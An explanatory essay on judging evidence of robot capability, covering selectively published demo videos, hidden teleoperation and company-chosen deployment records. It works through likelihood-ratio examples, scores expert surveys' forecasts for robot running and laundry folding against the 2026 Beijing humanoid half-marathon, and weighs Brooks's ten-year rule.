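Some faults appear only after much more use. Pras Velagapudi, chief technology officer of Agility Robotics, told Understanding AI that several of the company's humanoids had begun to fall over after a while in the field. One leg would fail when the robot crouched, then work normally once it stood up. A circuit board in the leg had been flexing over time, until crouching disconnected a cable and straightening the leg pushed it back in.

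The fault arose only after thousands of steps. A half-hour warehouse contest might involve crouching but too few steps to reveal the fault, and a half-marathon has enough steps but no crouching. An engineer inspecting a standing robot might have found nothing wrong. Having several robots at work also helped, because a single robot that falls may be a defective unit, but if several fall in the same way, the design is probably at fault.

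### How companies select their records

Companies choose where their robots work. According to Understanding AI, nearly every humanoid deployment involves a task that varies too much for conventional automation but not too much for current AI. A high success rate at such a site is real, but the company picked the job partly because its robot could do it. Waymo's record covers every driverless mile, but Waymo also chooses its cities. Agility keeps its working humanoids in enclosures away from people, so their record is no evidence of how safely they would work in a crowded room.

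Companies also choose what to count. Figure's package counter did not measure accuracy, and Amazon's success rate for its Vulcan arm left out the requests that its software had passed to people. In February 2026 Physical Intelligence published an account from a business that uses its models. The business reported higher success rates and faster packing at customers' sites, but it also mentioned a "remote intervention team", so a forecaster would need to know how much of the work people did, as with 1X's NEO.

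Failures are especially likely to go unreported. The public knows about Agility's loose cable because an executive described it after engineers had found the cause. A company has much less reason to discuss a fault it can't explain, or a customer who sent the robots back. Customers' own records would help, because a warehouse that pays for each parcel has to count the parcels itself and also knows how many its staff had to pick up off the floor.

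## How forecasters should weigh each kind of evidence

Customers seldom publish their own counts, so forecasters mostly work with clips, race results and a few trials. To combine them, a forecaster can estimate a likelihood ratio for each piece of evidence. This is the probability of seeing the evidence if the robot is good, divided by the probability of seeing it if the robot is bad. A ratio of 1 means the evidence doesn't help, because a bad robot would produce it as often as a good one.

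### A worked example

Suppose a forecaster wants to know whether a robot folds shirts successfully 90% of the time or 10% of the time. The company shoots 30 takes and publishes a successful one. A 90% robot is almost certain to succeed at least once in 30 takes, and a 10% robot does so 95.8% of the time (1 − 0.9^30). The likelihood ratio is 1/0.958, or about 1.04, so the video is only very weak evidence that the robot is the 90% one.

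Suppose instead that an outsider watches a single attempt, agreed on beforehand, by a robot known to be autonomous. If the robot succeeds, the ratio is 0.9/0.1, or 9.

If the outsider can't rule out a hidden operator, the same success is worth much less. Let q be the chance that an operator controls the robot, and assume that the operator always succeeds. The ratio is then

(q + 0.9(1 − q)) / (q + 0.1(1 − q)).

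With q at 50%, this is 0.95/0.55, or about 1.7.

Forecasters can update their odds by multiplying them by the likelihood ratio. A forecaster who gives the robot a 20% chance of being the good one has odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. The autonomous run has a ratio of 9, so it raises the odds to 0.25 × 9 = 2.25, a probability of 69%.

| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | A 20% forecast becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Video chosen from 30 takes | 1.04 | 21% |
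| One unselected run, 50% chance of a hidden operator | 1.7 | 30% |
| One unselected autonomous run | 9 | 69% |
| Two such runs, both successful | 81 | 95% |

A failure in an unselected run divides the odds by nine, even if an operator might have been involved, because the operator in this example never fails. But a clip of a failure picked from 30 runs is almost no evidence, since even a robot that succeeds 90% of the time has about a 96% chance of failing at least once in 30 runs.

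### How the ratios move

The numbers above depend on assumptions that a forecaster usually has to guess.

| Assumption | Likelihood ratio of a success |
|---|---|
| Best of 2 takes | 5.2 |
| Best of 5 takes | 2.4 |
| Best of 10 takes | 1.5 |
| One run, 10% chance of a hidden operator | 4.8 |
| One run, 90% chance of a hidden operator | 1.1 |
| One run, 50% chance of an operator who succeeds half the time | 2.3 |
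| One run, operator 20% likely if the robot is good and 80% likely if it is bad | 1.1 |

Even a 10% suspicion of teleoperation nearly halves the value of a successful run as evidence. The last row is probably the most realistic for a company's own stage show, because a company with a bad robot has more reason to hire an operator. A crew with a bad robot will also shoot more takes. If every crew keeps filming until an attempt works, a successful clip is certain whether the robot is good or bad, so its likelihood ratio is exactly 1.

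When the number of takes is unknown, forecasters should average the probability of seeing a success under each hypothesis across the possible numbers of takes, then divide one average by the other. If 1, 10 and 30 takes are equally likely, this gives a likelihood ratio of 1.7. Averaging the three likelihood ratios instead gives 3.9, which overstates how much the possibility of a single take strengthens the evidence.

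The ratio also depends on which two success rates the forecaster is comparing. The video from 30 takes can't distinguish a robot that succeeds 90% of the time from one that succeeds 10% of the time, but it can distinguish the 10% robot from one that succeeds once in 10,000 tries, with a ratio of about 320. A customer may need to know whether a robot succeeds 99% or 90% of the time. One success then has a ratio of only 1.1 in favor of 99%, so it takes about 23 successes in a row to match the ratio of 9 in the worked example. A single failure has a ratio of 10 in favor of 90%.

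Where a demonstration takes place can matter as much as whether it is honest. Suppose one robot succeeds 90% of the time in any kitchen, while another succeeds 90% of the time in its maker's kitchen but only 10% of the time elsewhere. A success in the maker's kitchen is equally likely with either robot, so its likelihood ratio is 1 even if a referee watches closely. A success in a stranger's kitchen is nine times as likely with the first robot, which gives a ratio of 9.

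With contests, the forecaster has to be clear about whose ability is in question. If 20 robots start and the headline reports that at least one finished, that result is only about 1.14 times as likely if a typical entrant succeeds 90% of the time as if it succeeds 10% of the time. If the forecaster picked out one robot before the start and that robot finished, the result is 9 times as likely if its success rate is 90% as if it is 10%.

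The method can also fail in two ways that don't show up in the arithmetic. First, multiplying ratios assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent, but ten news stories about one clip are one piece of evidence, and two runs on the same floor on the same afternoon are somewhere between one and two. Second, both hypotheses may be false. If a robot succeeds in five of ten trials, the likelihood ratio between a 90% and a 10% success rate is exactly 1, so the result favors neither, but it is about 165 times as probable for a robot that succeeds half the time as for either of the others. The robots that attempted Holson's household tasks succeeded 52% of the time on average, so a forecaster should always include a success rate in the middle.

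### What AI researchers predicted

Old forecasts show how hard it is to predict dates from evidence about robots. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) surveyed 352 machine-learning researchers in 2016 about 32 milestones. One milestone was to "beat the fastest human runners in a 5 kilometer race through city streets" while "using a bipedal robot body". Another was to "fold laundry as well and as fast as the median human clothing store employee".

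The survey asked when each task would be feasible, meaning that one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to. Only 28 people answered the question about the race, and 30 answered the one about laundry. Their combined forecasts gave the race a 50% chance of being feasible within 11.8 years (by early 2028) and laundry a 50% chance within 5.6 years (by around the start of 2022).

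Researchers answered the same questions in 2022 and 2023. Scott Alexander's essay *Through a Glass Darkly* lists the 2022 medians. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) plots the 2023 dates on a chart without printing them, but the order of the tasks allows an estimate. Laundry comes before writing a best-selling novel, which AI Impacts, the group that ran the survey, puts at about 2030. The race comes after the novel, but it is not among the six tasks that an earlier version of the paper (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) lists as taking more than ten years.

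| Survey | Beat the fastest runners over 5 km | Fold laundry like shop staff |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2028 | 2022 |
| 2022 | 2032 | 2027 |
| 2023 | About 2030 to 2033 | By about 2030 |

The 2016 dates come from curves fitted to everyone's answers. Alexander instead uses simple medians, which put the race in 2026 and laundry in mid-2021. By his count, the forecasts moved later between 2016 and 2022, by six years for the race and five and a half for laundry. In both years, the typical respondent thought the race was about ten years away and laundry about five. Alexander suspects that people choose a number that sounds right for a hard or medium-hard problem, whatever the year. Most of the 2022 respondents were different people, so the forecasts could have shifted without anyone changing their mind.

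*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a later date for laundry, from a separate survey in 2019. The median answer from 19 people was ten years, or 2029. Answers ranged from zero to 15 years, so at least one expert thought that robots could already do it.

### Does the half-marathon settle the race?

The autonomous Honor robot that won Beijing's half-marathon in April 2026 finished in 50:26, according to the Associated Press, averaging 11:57 per 5 km. That is 38 seconds faster than the 12:35 the Ugandan runner Joshua Cheptegei ran for 5,000 metres on a track in 2020, and the robot kept up its pace for more than four times the distance.

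The survey asked what was feasible, which doesn't require a robot to have raced the fastest humans over 5 km. A 5 km race would also be easier on the robot's motors and battery than the Beijing half-marathon was. A strict judge could still object that no such race has happened, since the people who ran in Beijing were in a separate lane and the record holder wasn't there.

Another objection is that the winner probably fell near the finish and needed people to help it up. But a robot that falls once per half-marathon on average would run 5 km without falling about 79% of the time (e^(−5/21.1)). The verdict also doesn't depend on the winner, since the runner-up's time of about 51 minutes is a pace of roughly 12:05 per 5 km.

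The teams in Beijing could map the course in advance. This preparation matters less for the milestone than it would for a claim about navigation, because the event met the milestone's only requirements, a two-legged robot and city streets.

The half-marathon therefore shows that robots have reached the milestone. By the survey's definition, they reached it even earlier. Honor won about a year after entering robotics, so the task was arguably feasible by the spring of 2025, when the best robot in that year's race was still moving at a jogger's pace. That makes the 2016 forecast about three years too late and the 2022 forecast about seven years too late.

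### Can videos settle the laundry question?

The laundry milestone is harder to judge because it compares the robot with a typical shop worker on both quality and speed. Suppose a worker folds 98% of garments properly and a robot folds 50% properly. The chance that the robot fails all of 30 takes is less than one in a billion, so a clip of one success doesn't show whether the robot is as reliable as the worker.

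A selected video can still count against a robot. If the robot takes several times as long as a person in the company's best take, its ordinary attempts are unlikely to be faster. Physical Intelligence's robot folded an inside-out T-shirt in 2025, but on almost all of its tasks it took four to ten times as long as a person. That is good evidence that this robot, at least, did not meet the standard.

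A proper test would take only eight hours of folding, at half a minute per garment. Fifteen shop workers and the robot could each fold the same 60 garments from the shop's stock, and a judge who didn't know who had folded what could count the bad folds. The robot would pass if it made no more bad folds than the median worker and took no longer. If it folded all 60 garments well, that would also support a success rate of at least 95%.

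No laboratory is known to have passed such a test, so the 2016 median forecast of 2022 was too early. But nobody can immediately check whether the task is still infeasible. If a laboratory could build such a robot within the next 12 months, the task is already feasible, and outsiders may not find out until the end of 2027.

Forecasters should always check the original question before scoring it, because a paraphrase can change the verdict. Alexander's table has robots folding laundry "as well as the best humans", a much higher bar than the original question's median shop worker. *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"* (2023) shortens the running milestone to "Beat a human in a 5km race". The winning robot in the 2025 half-marathon ran at a pace of about 38 minutes per 5 km, so it could have beaten plenty of humans.

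### How good were the forecasts?

The 2023 scoring exercise used the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. The researchers' 2016 forecasts scored 0.21 across all 32 milestones. Randomly shuffling their forecast dates among the milestones gave 0.31, so the researchers had some idea of which milestones would come first.

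That skill did not extend to the two robot tasks. Respondents in all three surveys expected the laundry task to become feasible before the race, but the race came first. The scoring exercise found in 2023 that robotics had moved more slowly than expected, which was fair at the time but would have been a poor guide to progress in running. The laundry forecast may prove even worse. In 2016 the median respondent gave the task a 90% chance of being feasible within ten years, or by mid-2026. If it was not feasible by then, that forecast alone scores 0.81.

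The respondents were machine-learning researchers, not mainly roboticists, and may have judged the two tasks by how hard people find them. A forecaster would do better to ask how much a task depends on objects that bend or move.

Contest results would not have been enough to predict the dates either. Most of the robots in the April 2025 half-marathon failed to finish, and a forecaster who relied on that alone would have expected a long wait for better performance. The result was accurate evidence of what those robots could do at the time, but it showed very little about how fast they would improve.

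### Paid hours

Jonathan Hurst of Agility Robotics told the Associated Press that he would measure progress by hours of autonomous work that also "generate real economic value". When a customer is paying for the work, it is harder for the robot's maker to pick favorable attempts.

The likelihood ratio works for hours too. Compare a robot that fails every 100 hours on average with one that fails every 10. If a robot works T hours without a failure, the ratio is

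e^(T/10 − T/100) = e^(0.09T).

One eight-hour shift gives a ratio of about 2, a full day about 9, and a 40-hour week about 37. Paid hours are therefore strong evidence if someone counts remote help and rejected items as failures.

Records of paid work are less useful for forecasting because they arrive late. By the time a robot has worked thousands of paid hours, its customers already know it is useful, but forecasters want to know years earlier. Hurst's measure is best for checking whether a prediction came true, and forecasters have to base the prediction itself on other evidence.

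### Ten years from laboratory to product

Rodney Brooks's rule is that a technology rarely takes less than ten years to get from a laboratory demonstration into a deployed robot. Understanding AI quotes him explaining that it takes time to find out how well a method works, and to understand it well enough that it is unlikely to fail when the robot works by itself.

If demonstrated skills rarely reach deployed robots within ten years, and "rarely" means one time in ten, a forecaster who sees a new skill demonstrated today should give it about a 10% chance of being in a deployed robot by the end of 2036. The rule fits the cases with long records. Amazon held its first picking contest in 2015, and in early 2025 the company's Vulcan arm still left about a quarter of its requests to people. Driverless cars also took longer than ten years. The roboticists Stefanie Tellex and David Watkins wrote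 that work on handling objects feels "like it felt in 2015 in self-driving cars". Waymo's service has reached 11 cities in the 11 years since then, so if the comparison holds, robots that handle objects will be useful but limited in the late 2030s.

It isn't always obvious when to start counting, however, because a robot's first teleoperated success, first autonomous success and first success in a stranger's home can be many years apart. The rule also rests on Brooks's memory alone, though he has had a long career in which to notice exceptions.

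### Could the frontier be ahead of the contests?

Some forecasters think public evidence makes robots look further behind than they are, because leading companies stay out of contests, as Paxton argued in *How do We Quantify Progress in Robotics?*. For example, the winner of the trials for DARPA's 2015 rescue contest withdrew before the final, and Amazon's picking contest may also have missed strong entrants.

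Because many companies stay out of robot contests, it makes sense to treat a contest's best result as a minimum for the whole field, but not to assume that an absent company has something better. Suppose companies with strong robots enter 20% of the time and those with weak robots 5% of the time. Staying out then has a likelihood ratio of 0.80/0.95, or 0.84, which would lower a 20% forecast that a company has a strong robot to 17%. If companies with strong robots were more likely to stay out, the ratio would be above 1, but probably not by much, since most companies of either kind never enter.

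Companies' absence from contests also varies by skill. Honor and Unitree race their robots in public, and Booster's humanoids fill the RoboCup fields, so contests probably show close to the best that robots can do in running and football. The gap is likely to be wider for work with the hands, where American start-ups have published some of the best results. Even there, contest results sometimes match the best that companies have shown. Humanoids at the 2026 Games in Beijing struggled to hammer nails, and by September no company had announced a solution to Holson's nail task.

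### Could learning methods shorten the delay?

The other reply to Brooks is that his ten-year figure comes from a time when engineers had to build each skill separately. The main counterexamples are models from Generalist and Skild AI that learn from a single demonstration, and Skild's can do this for tasks of up to ten minutes. At a trade show earlier in 2026, Generalist showed a robot taking a phone out of its box and putting it back. The company said it had only a few days to prepare and had not trained the robot in the exhibition hall. Several roboticists told Understanding AI that this was the most impressive demonstration there. Rhoda AI, another start-up, says it is working on more than 100 uses in factories and warehouses.

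These are companies' accounts of their own demonstrations, so the ratios above apply to them. Generalist's chief executive, Pete Florence, considers the problem of handling new backgrounds basically solved, at least for his company, but said a robot trained to put a lunchbox into a backpack with a zip might not cope with one with buckles.

Better learning methods can shorten only part of the delay. If teaching the skill takes five of Brooks's ten years, and hardware, safety and cost take the other five, no learning method could bring the total below five years. Humanoids' motors still overheat, and a legged robot whose motors stop will fall on whatever is beside it. 1X plans to exclude families with young children from tests of its home humanoid.

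Ten years is therefore a reasonable starting point for a legged robot that works among people. For an arm bolted to the floor or a robot on wheels, in a job where a mistake means one dropped parcel, a forecaster could go down to five or six, because the safety and hardware problems are smaller. If, by the end of 2030, customers are paying for robots that perform several of the skills on Holson's first list without remote operators, five years will have been enough and Brooks's rule will need replacing.

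### Comparing the kinds of evidence

| Kind of evidence | Question it answers best | Usual bias | Detail to look for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited company video | Is this movement possible at all? | The maker publishes its best take | Number of takes, control method, playback speed |
| Live show or livestream | Can the whole arrangement work in one go, or for days? | Scripts, hidden operators, a lenient definition of failure | Who controls the hands, and what counts as a failure |
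| Driverless car race | Can a vehicle cover an unfamiliar route by itself? | Too short to reveal rare failures | Share of starters that finish, and distance between failures |
| Rescue contest | How much can a robot do with limited human help? | Expert operators, and scores that count only the best run | What the operator can see and send, and the number of resets |
| RoboCup | Whose software is better on similar robots? | Rules that change every year, and teams that specialise in them | Rule changes, and results against the same opponents |
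| Humanoid race | How fast and durable are the legs? | A prepared course, and hosts who publicise records | Measured time before any coefficient, falls, battery swaps |
| Contest of manual work | Can a robot finish several steps in a place its team did not choose? | Few runs, and leading companies that stay away | Completion rate for the whole field, split by control method |
| Repeated trials | How often does the robot succeed under stated conditions? | The developer's own rooms and judges | Number of trials fixed in advance, and who judged them |
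| Record of robots at work | How long does the robot work between failures, and at what cost? | The company chooses the site and what to count | Remote help, refused requests, and the customer's own count |
| Survey of researchers | What did the field expect at the time? | Dates that move back as the years pass | The exact wording, and the definition of "feasible" |
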